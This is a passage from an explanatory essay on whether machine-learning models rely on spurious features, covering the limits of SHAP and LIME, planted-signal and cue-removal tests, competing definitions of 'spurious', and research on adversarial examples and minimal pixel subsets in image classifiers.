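The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive way to assign credit that meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

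SHAP can still mislead people despite these properties. For example, a second network could have the four expected scores 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90. SHAP again gives the scanner 0.35 and the patch 0.45. In this network each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, while in the first network the two together add much more than the sum of what each adds alone. Nobody could use the SHAP scores for this patient to tell the two networks apart.

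SHAP can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Imagine that half of a hospital's X-rays show a metal token and come from a portable scanner, and the other half have neither. A network outputs 1 if it finds the token and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. If we know that an image came from the portable scanner, the expected output rises to 1, because every portable image has a token. Lundberg and Lee's definition splits this increase of 0.5 equally, so the token gets 0.25 and so does the scanner, which the network ignores.

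To simplify the calculation, SHAP software can assume that the features are independent. In this example, that assumption leads SHAP to assign 0.5 to the token and 0 to the scanner, which is correct. But the calculation requires the network's output for X-rays that have a token and were not taken with a portable scanner, and the hospital has no such images. A real network may respond to an unfamiliar combination in ways that have little to do with how it handles actual patients' X-rays.

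### The right features and the wrong rule

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested LIME and SHAP on a problem where they knew the correct rule. Under a fictional welfare law, a pensioner can claim a benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital if six conditions hold. One condition is that the pensioner is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man. Another is that the pensioner lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles from it if the spouse is an out-patient. They generated artificial cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones.

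A network trained on 50,000 cases got 99.8% of new cases right. The researchers then gave it cases in which five conditions held and only the sixth decided the answer. It got 64% right when the sixth was the distance condition and 60% when it was the age condition, compared with 50% for random guessing. The ordinary test did not reveal this weakness because most ineligible applicants failed several conditions at once, so a network that used only four of the six could in theory score 98.95%.

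The attribution methods revealed this fault in one network but not in another. For a network trained on only 2,400 cases, SHAP ranked distance about as low as the irrelevant facts, and the spouse's in-patient status was not in the top 20. Anyone who knew the law could see that something was wrong. For the network trained on 50,000 cases, both facts scored high and the explanation looked sound. That network did use both facts, but it didn't combine them as the law requires.

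Steging and colleagues also trained a network on 50,000 cases in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. This network scored 97% on the distance cases and 98.5% on the age cases. Targeted cases like these are a better check than a list of important features, but writing them requires knowing the rule. A benefits office can work from its written rules, but there is no complete written rule for recognising pneumonia that a radiologist could use in the same way.

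### Looking for a planted signal

When nobody knows the rule, researchers can plant a signal in the training data and see whether an explanation method finds it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) gave photographs of birds random labels, then altered every photograph that had one particular label, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. The birds no longer helped predict the label, so any network with over 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration.

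A faithful attribution would put nearly all its weight on the altered area. Of the five methods, which included LIME, SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69% of its weight there. The altered area covered 40% of the picture on average, so weight spread at random would have put about 40% there. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although both were equally informative about the label.

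In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

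They then checked that these networks had come to rely on the signal, using what they call the spurious score:

spurious score = P(the network predicts class j once the signal is added, given that it did not predict j before)

Class j is the one whose training images carried the signal. Suppose a network classifies 200 untagged X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and pasting the tag onto them changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty". Its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

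The tests covered three kinds of explanation, but not LIME or SHAP. Four attribution methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) mapped the important pixels. TCAV measured how strongly a class depended on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on an output.

When the researchers knew about the tag and examined tagged images, the maps highlighted it fairly well. On the bone-age task, their similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also tended to highlight it (0.46 to 0.61), so a highlighted tag wasn't good evidence that the network relied on it.

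Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without one. TCAV gave similar results for spurious and normal networks when the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand. Three of the four attribution methods produced noticeably different maps for the two kinds of network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 on the bone-age task, but a hospital with a single network has no normal version to compare it with. People may also never think of the signal, and Booth suggests an image's resolution as an example in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*.

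Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. For the spurious networks, the median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
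|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious networks. The explanations made unwarned participants more cautious, but they still rated these networks a 3, the middle of the scale, and those who saw influential training images gave normal networks a 3 too. These methods are therefore more useful for checking a suspicion about a visible signal than for finding a signal that nobody suspects.

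### Why agreement between methods isn't enough

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that several explanation methods may all be wrong even when they agree. They want each method to be tested on its own before its agreement with the others is trusted. To pass, a method must give similar explanations for similar models and cases, and different explanations for different ones.

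Some popular methods fail this test. Earlier researchers compared heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from untrained networks with random weights, and many were strikingly similar. If two such methods agree, they may only be highlighting the same edges and shapes in the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. Schuster and Boge accept that even methods that pass may give wrong explanations, because a consistent explanation isn't necessarily correct.

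In the welfare experiment, Steging and colleagues used both LIME and SHAP so that their findings wouldn't depend on one method. The two methods didn't contradict each other, and neither revealed the fault in the network with 99.8% accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP produce the same form of explanation, a sum in which each feature contributes a fixed amount, so both can miss a fault in how a network combines its features.

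### Changing the feature and watching the output

A stronger check is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. The spurious score does this by adding a signal to images, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does it by removing cues from text.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that they had trained to compare pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, a second sentence with a word like "never" or "not" is more likely than others to be a contradiction. A model could have learned to rely on such words, but the correlation alone doesn't show that it did. The procedure for finding out is:

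1. **Define the cue.** Write it as a line of code that gives yes or no for any pair of sentences. In UNMASK, the language model GPT-4o proposes the cues, and statistical tests keep those that reliably go with a label.
2. **Screen it on examples where cue and label disagree.** Take pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. Compare how often the model answers "contradiction" for these with how often it does so when the cue is absent. A higher rate is grounds for suspicion, but sentences with negation words may differ from the others in other ways too.
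3. **Rewrite the text.** GPT-4o removes the cue while trying to keep the correct answer the same. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model works out the answer without seeing the original label.
4. **Compare each pair with its rewritten version.** Subtract the model's original probability for "contradiction" from its new one, and average the differences. UNMASK counts the cue as used if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the result is statistically significant at the 1% level.

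Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs that aren't contradictions, 200 have a negation word in the second sentence. The model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 50 of those 200 (25%) and for 80 of the other 800 (10%). Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the cue passes the screen.

The researchers then rewrite 100 pairs that contain the cue and really are contradictions. If the first sentence is "The hotel was full", they might change the second from "The hotel had no guests" to "The hotel was empty". The model answered "contradiction" for 90 of the originals and does so for 78 of the new versions. It has dropped that answer in 14 pairs and adopted it in 2. If the rewriting made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 4 times in 1,000. The model does seem to use the cue. (UNMASK averages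 probabilities instead of counting changed answers, so it can also detect smaller shifts.)

In the study, all ten cues passed the screen for both models. The rewritten texts confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so stopping at the screen would have left four claims about RoBERTa unconfirmed. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 points. The largest drop was 15 points, for a cue based on the number of words the two sentences shared.

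The method depends on good rewriting. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted texts from this task and a second task, and found that the rewriting had preserved the correct answer in 94 and removed the cue in 98. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can't keep every other property of a text fixed. They also usually removed several cues at once, so the drop for any single cue may overstate its effect.

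### When the check finds nothing

If removing a cue makes no measurable difference, the check hasn't shown that the model relies on it, so a buyer has no grounds to reject the model for that reason. The buyer can't clear the model either, because the check can miss a cue that the model uses.

The sample may be too small to detect an effect. One cue in UNMASK was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest link to contradiction of all ten cues, but it was rare, and only 27 usable pairs were left for the final test. The average drop of 7.4 points wasn't statistically significant, although it was larger than the drops for two cues that passed on BERT with 75 and 78 pairs (6.7 and 6.8 points). Ravuru and Srivastava lean towards thinking that the models don't use this cue, but they calculate that a test this small had only a 34% chance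 of detecting an effect of the size they saw. With 25 pairs, the result in the invented example wouldn't have been significant either. The same 12-point drop could come from three answers changing in one direction and none in the other, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four.

The model may also have another way to reach the same output. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that gives a positive answer if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both. Erasing the metal token from an X-ray might not change the output for the same reason, since most other parts of an NIH image also reveal the hospital.

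Something similar may explain UNMASK's results on film reviews. Removing words such as "terrible" had no significant effect for any of the 13 word lists tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the model is supposed to measure. But the result doesn't show that the model ignores "terrible", because the rewritten reviews had to remain negative and the model could still recognise them as negative from other words.

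A developer can find out how informative a negative result is by doing a dry run, as Zhou and colleagues advise. The developer trains a second model that has to use a known cue and applies the same check to it. If the check misses that cue, its failure to find anything in the real model means very little.

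## Saying by which standard the reason is wrong

Suppose somebody showed that the pneumonia network uses the metal tokens, by erasing them from some X-rays and pasting them onto others. Most machine-learning researchers would then call the token a spurious feature, but they could mean several different things by "spurious".

Bell and Wang studied what researchers mean by "spurious". They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and were free to download. They drew 200 at random, discarded weak preprints and off-topic papers, and kept 49. They then added 16 frequently cited papers from reference lists, for a total of 65. Bell and Wang each coded every paper separately, then agreed on a list of themes and assigned one or more to each paper, or noted that it gave no definition. They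 identified four standards: relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness. They don't claim the list is complete, and they found that researchers usually state their standard loosely.

### Four standards

By the standard of relevance, a model should use only correlations that are relevant to its task. For example, flowers often appear in the insect pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and some researchers called the flowers spurious because they aren't part of an insect. But what is relevant depends on how somebody framed the task. Another ImageNet picture shows a person posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. The photographer was probably photographing the angler, but each picture gets one of 1,000 labels, which include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". The correct label is therefore "tench", and only the fish counts as relevant.

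Relevance is easier to settle in mathematics, because anyone who can solve a problem can check whether a given number affects the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes a test for language models that adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in a standard set. The test measures the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of a quarter.

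The standard of generalizability requires correlations to hold for new data. A classifier that learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them fails on a picture of a cow in a desert. But no function generalizes to all possible data, because for any correlation we can imagine data in which it doesn't hold. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which data they have in mind. Some ask for "natural" shifts, which could mean photographs from another city or from another continent.

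Anyone who objects that a model won't generalize may need to specify which patients they mean, as well as which hospital. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who found that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

Other researchers want models to use the correlations a person would use. They object, for instance, that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as an animal's fur or skin, while people rely mostly on shape. This standard assumes that researchers know how people see, but psychologists have done most of their experiments in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differed substantially elsewhere. People also often want a system that does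 better than they do. A network restricted to the signs radiologists already use might be more consistent than they are, but it could never find a sign they had missed.

The remaining standard is harm. Amazon built a recruiting tool that marked down women's résumés because most of the résumés it learned from came from men. A harmful correlation can also be stable. Minority groups attract a lot of online abuse, so words for those groups predict abusive posts. A filter that relies on those words will also remove harmless posts in which people call themselves gay or lesbian.

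Whether a correlation does harm depends on what people do with the output. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and classifiers trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Some researchers reject any use of a protected attribute such as gender. Bell and Wang doubt that using it here does much damage, since the output is only a hair colour. The same correlation would be more harmful if an employer used it to sort applicants.

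### When "spurious" means "not causal"

Statisticians define a spurious correlation in one way, as a correlation that isn't causal. On a popular view of causation, X causes Y if changing X would change Y.

Bell and Wang illustrate the definition with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tides and brightness is spurious, because a barrier that held back the tide wouldn't make the night any darker. It is still useful, because someone who recorded the brightness of each night could predict the tides reasonably well. (The largest tides come at both full and new moon, so they would coincide with the brightest and darkest nights.) The correlation should last as long as the moon does, though the predictions would go wrong if someone installed floodlights next to the light meter.

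The definition has a different problem in medicine, where the disease usually causes the evidence. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes medical imaging tasks this way, with an underlying condition that influences the image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, and adding one to the image would not make anyone ill. A model that could use only the causes of a disease would have to ignore the best signs of it. A more lenient definition that included effects as well as causes would allow the cloudy patch and still exclude the token, but it would also exclude the brightness of the night as a way to predict tides.

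*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only causes of the outcome with models that used all available features, across 16 tasks. One task was to predict who has been diagnosed with diabetes. The causes included education and past smoking, and the effects included high blood pressure and heart disease. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate, both on the populations they were trained on and on new ones.

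Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the non-causal features in three of these datasets happened to be stable, while several supposed causes were not. They show what difference this makes with a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here x is a cause of y, r stands for the other features, and s controls how those features relate to y. In training, s was 1. The model that used all the features did better when s was still 1 in the test, but the model that used only x did better when s was −1, which reversed the relationship between the other features and y. So learning that a feature is non-causal is a reason to check whether it is stable, but doesn't show that it is unstable.

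### Formal definitions

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature without mentioning causes. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and call the thing to be predicted y. Their definition, which they state in terms of conditional independence, amounts to two conditions:

- In training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core).
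- In use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

In the training data, the spurious part adds information about y beyond what the core part provides, but it adds none when the model is in use.

Suppose the core is what the lungs look like. Among training patients with the same faint shadow on the lung, 40 of 100 with one kind of token have pneumonia, compared with 5 of 100 with another kind. A doctor who had seen the shadow would still learn something from the token. At the hospital that installs the network, 15 of 100 patients with that shadow have pneumonia whichever token they have, so the token is spurious there, though not at the hospitals that supplied the training data, as long as their pneumonia rates stay different.

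The definition doesn't specify which part of the input is the core. It can also miss obvious cases. If the animal's shape determined the label of every training photograph, the grass would add no information beyond the shape, and the first condition would fail, so the grass would not count as spurious even for a classifier that used only the grass.

Tanaka and colleagues apply the definition to a case where they can prove that some information is irrelevant. Their models predict which of two algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms only compare heights, so stretching the function's heights without changing their order doesn't change how they search. A model that used every available feature of the function had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On stretched functions its R² fell to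 0.23, although the right answers were the same. A model restricted to features that stretching can't affect scored 0.45 on both the original and stretched functions. Someone whose functions all resembled the original ones would still get better predictions from the model that used the irrelevant information. Nobody has a comparable proof for X-rays, because the way pneumonia shows up in them doesn't follow rules that people wrote.

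A word can also be spurious by one definition and not by another. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two definitions. Under the first, which Gardner and colleagues proposed, any single word that helps predict the label is spurious. Under the second, which is causal, a word is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label.

If 40 of 100 restaurant reviews praise the pizza, 10 criticise the pizza, 10 praise the sushi and 40 criticise the sushi, a review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" wouldn't turn praise into criticism. "Pizza" is spurious under both definitions. Another 100 reviews might be divided equally among "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" by itself predicts whether a review is positive, because each occurs in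 as many positive reviews as negative ones. Yet changing either word reverses the verdict on the food.

In ordinary reviews the numbers are rarely so even, so "wasn't" and "delicious" usually help predict the label. Both words are spurious under Gardner's definition, and neither is under the causal one. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, on which the correct label does depend, are the more common type in language tasks. Many researchers would object to a model that relied on "wasn't" but not to one that relied on "delicious", and Eisenstein points out that neither definition distinguishes the two. He concludes that nobody can meaningfully define spuriousness without knowledge of the subject.

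Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that researchers still have no unified definition of a shortcut, and propose one that compares two features. In their example, a model has to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and the digits are red or green. They look at pairs of images in which colour and digit conflict. A model that goes only by colour gives different answers for a red 3 and a green 3, and the same answer for a red 3 and a red 7, so it gets the maximum shortcut bias of 1. A model that goes only by the digit gets 0. They also prove that if some feature always gives the right label, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. Since nearly every model makes some mistakes, the definition is too broad for deciding whether to accept a model.

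### The Justification Deficit

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the causal standard measurable. It draws on the philosophical distinction between true and justified belief to propose a measure called the Justification Deficit, the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. A network that was 95% sure of pneumonia because of a metal token would be a clear example of this dependence. The measure is meant for evaluating models, not for training them. In experiments on two benchmarks with a known causal structure, high accuracy didn't guarantee a low deficit, and standard training routinely traded justification for accuracy.

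Those results are good evidence that a model can be accurate without relying on causes, but it is less clear that such a model's predictions are unjustified. A sailor who predicts tides from how bright the night is relies on something that doesn't affect the sea. If he has kept careful records, a reliabilist would say his predictions are justified, and most people would agree if he also knew about the moon.

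Someone also has to decide which features are causally irrelevant before measuring the deficit. The structure of the two benchmarks was known, but the structure of hospital data usually isn't. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar test, in which an analyst varies a property that the analyst "believes should be causally irrelevant". The result is wrong if that belief is wrong. Even after consulting published research and a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt could classify 13 of the 25 features in the diabetes data only as "arguably causal". Obesity is one of them, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

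A low deficit wouldn't answer every complaint either. A model may rely on a real cause that the law forbids it to use.

### Three features compared

Three features show how the verdict depends on the standard. The first is the metal token, assuming that the pneumonia network uses it. The second is a hypothetical texture in lung X-rays that predicts pneumonia at every hospital that will use the network, although no radiologist has noticed it and nobody knows what produces it. The third is a driver's sex in a hypothetical insurer's model, which predicts lower claims for women. Suppose that this difference has held in every region for decades and that human underwriters relied on it until a law banned the practice.

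| Standard | Metal token | Unfamiliar texture | Driver's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Wrong, if the task is to examine the lungs | Unknown | Acceptable, if the task is to predict claims |
| Generalizability | Wrong outside the training hospitals | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Human-likeness | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Harmfulness | Depends on use | No known harm | Wrong |
| Causation | Wrong | Unknown | Disputed |
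| Tanaka and colleagues' definition | Spurious outside the training hospitals | Not spurious | Not spurious |

The harm from the token depends on which hospitals' X-rays are in the queue. If every X-ray comes from one hospital and has the same token, the token may raise all the scores by about the same amount and leave the order unchanged. If one radiology service reads X-rays for both hospitals, NIH patients with pneumonia could wait behind healthy patients from Mount Sinai.

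The judgment that relying on the token isn't human-like also needs a qualification. A radiologist wouldn't look for pneumonia in a piece of metal, but a doctor who knew that one hospital had far more pneumonia than another would reasonably suspect it sooner in that hospital's patients.

Researchers disagree about whether a driver's sex can be a cause of claims, because nobody can change a person's sex in an experiment to see what happens to the claims. Nastl and Hardt mention the debate over such characteristics and decided to count them as causes.

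### What evidence could answer the complaint

Suppose a doctor tells a developer that the pneumonia network uses a spurious feature, and the developer returns with good results from five more hospitals. The results are a useful answer if she was worried that the network would fail elsewhere, at least for hospitals like those five. But they don't address her objection if she meant that a diagnosis should be based on the lungs. In that case, the two of them first have to agree on what the network is for.

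A critic who objects that no radiologist would use the feature needs evidence of what skilled radiologists look at and how far they agree. She also needs to explain why the network should work the way they do. A critic who objects that the network causes harm needs to know who receives the wrong outputs and what happens to them as a result.

More data can even strengthen a complaint. If the insurer tested its model in ten more regions, each success would confirm that the model can profitably use a driver's sex.

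The complaint also affects who has to produce the evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that developers and the authorities that use a model have to demonstrate its reliability, because assessing it takes statistical and technical expertise that ordinary people can't be expected to have. But if the law forbids using sex, a man who pays more for insurance because of his sex only has to show that the model used it, and doesn't need to dispute the model's accuracy.

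Researchers sometimes combine these complaints. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) lists background, colour and sensitive demographic variables together as "spurious attributes" that models should learn to ignore. The same test can detect reliance on any of them, but the remedies differ. A developer can weaken the link between cows and grass by adding photographs of cows on beaches, but adding more drivers to the insurer's data won't weaken the link between sex and claims, because that link also exists outside the data.

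## Measuring how much a rejected feature contributes to performance

When a doctor objects to a feature, the developer may answer that the model works anyway. That can be true, as it was for the rule that ranked patients only by hospital. People can name the hospital as a feature, but image classifiers can also get much of their accuracy from patterns nobody can see.

### Accuracy from invisible patterns

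The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these examples can arise because classifiers use faint patterns that help predict the label. Many researchers had treated them as flaws in the classifier.

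Their definitions cover a task with two categories, such as cats (y = −1) and dogs (y = +1). A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, whether or not a model uses it. Its values are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

- **Useful:** E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0, where E is the average over all pictures. The feature tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats.
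- **Robustly useful:** E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where δ is any change from an allowed set, such as changes too small to notice. The feature still helps after someone has made the worst allowed change to every picture.
- **Useful but non-robust:** the feature meets the first condition, but doesn't meet the second even with γ = 0.

Suppose ear shape is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an unnoticeable change can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.2, a usefulness of at least 0.6 remains, so ear shape is robust. A faint texture matches the label in 80% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.6, but an unnoticeable change can lower y · f(x) by 2, which leaves −1.4. Anyone who alters the pictures can make the texture indicate the wrong animal. The texture is still right in 80% of unaltered pictures, though, and ordinary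 training uses any feature that helps with those.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. One of their collections was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories. The procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target category t for each training photograph x. In one version the choice is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every bird, say, gets the target "cat".
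3. Alter the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to t. The altered photograph is the x′ that minimises L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where L is the classifier's error for the label t and ε is a small limit on the change.
4. Label the altered photograph t.
5. Train a new classifier on the altered photographs alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with photographs of birds under the label "cat". The new classifiers nevertheless got many of the ordinary test photographs right:

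| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer categories. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence, because a classifier that had learned only from what a person could see in those training photographs would get the test photographs wrong. For example, it would call birds cats. The correct answers must therefore have come mostly from the slight alterations.

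So a model can perform well using features that people would reject, or at least couldn't recognise. The figures don't measure how much of the original classifier's 95.3% accuracy came from such features, because visible and invisible patterns can each be enough to classify the same photograph.

Ilyas and colleagues add that as long as a model relies on these patterns, we shouldn't expect its explanation to be both faithful and meaningful to people. Developers can discourage the model from using them with adversarial training, which trains it on pictures altered to fool it, but this often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ilyas said in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the loss "is not necessarily a bad thing". He thought the lower score was probably more realistic if we expect a model to recognise images as people do.

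### Objections to the experiment

Some of the visible features may still have got into the training set. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple model on only ten robust features, which small changes provably can't reverse. With the random-label set, the model got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, well above guessing, so the alterations had also strengthened some robust features. With the fixed-rule set, it got 6.8% right, below guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result was better supported, and Ilyas's team replied that they had built that set partly to deal with this problem.

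In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered the photographs differently. He trained ten extra networks and looked for changes that fooled the original network but none of the ten. These changes fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, against 82.5% for the standard method. A classifier trained on the altered photographs got only 2.8% of the ordinary test photographs right, because it had learned the wrong labels it was given, such as "cat" for a bird. The changes exploited quirks of one network and carried no useful information about the animals.

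In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features. That seems fair, but Nakkiran's result still matters for measuring a feature's contribution, because a change to the input can alter a model's output without changing anything that makes the model accurate.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, used it to label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels scored 49.7%. Wallace argued that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but said that this information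 consists of useful features. For example, a network that associates green with frogs may label a horse on grass a frog. A second network trained on this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer. Nakkiran's results support Engstrom and colleagues' view, because a new network learned almost nothing useful from his photographs even though their labels also matched a trained network's outputs.

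In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the invisible patterns should be called "useful". They tested the patterns with ordinary training and with three methods that don't need labels, such as having a network fill in missing parts of pictures. For each method, they divided the accuracy from these patterns by the accuracy from ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for robust features. They concluded that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that the patterns capture what makes something a bird, but they still raise the accuracy of a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

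Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and many tiny changes to overlapping features can add up to a large change in one of them. The accuracy figures hold whether or not this is correct, but they don't show whether the patterns are artefacts, which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses.

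### Fifty pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, left the pixels unaltered and looked for the smallest set that was enough for a network to classify a photograph. For CIFAR-10 they did this as follows:

1. Take a photograph that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
2. Replace one pixel with the average value for all images, choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat until no original pixels are left.
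3. Start from the blank picture and restore pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the confidence is back to 99%.

The restored pixels are a sufficient subset, meaning a minimal set S for which f(x_S) ≥ τ. Here x_S is the picture with everything outside S masked, f is the network's confidence in its original answer, and τ is the threshold. The search takes one step at a time, so it may miss a smaller set elsewhere in the picture. For the larger ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues removed pixels in batches.

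On average, less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 photograph was enough, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. For ImageNet photographs, the model needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

Four people then tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that were missing 95% of their pixels. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with roughly 94% for people who saw whole photographs.

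To check whether the networks were simply overconfident about meaningless specks, Carter and colleagues cut every training and test photograph down to 5% of its pixels and trained new networks on the fragments. ResNet18 networks scored 95.0% on the test fragments, almost the same as the 95.2% they scored when trained and tested on whole photographs. Carter and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a property of the benchmarks as well as the models. The patterns hold in both the training and test photographs, so a network that uses them gets an excellent score that doesn't reveal the problem.

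The 5% figure probably understates how much information a network needs, though. Another network chose the pixels after processing each whole photograph, including those in the test set, so its choice may have revealed its answer. Selecting pixels at random avoids this problem. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels, ResNet18 scored 51.3%, which is five times better than guessing but far below 95%.

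They also reduced the reliance on a few pixels by blanking a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing. This lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Whether the fragile patterns helped therefore depended on the test photographs.

### Tests on newer vision models

Both sets of experiments tested image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, studied 15 classifiers, some much larger than those. They looked for small sets of pixels that were sufficient for a classifier to give the same answer as it gave for the whole image. EVA Giant, with a billion parameters, needed an average of 5.4% of the image. Older Inception networks needed 23% to 25% and were less accurate.

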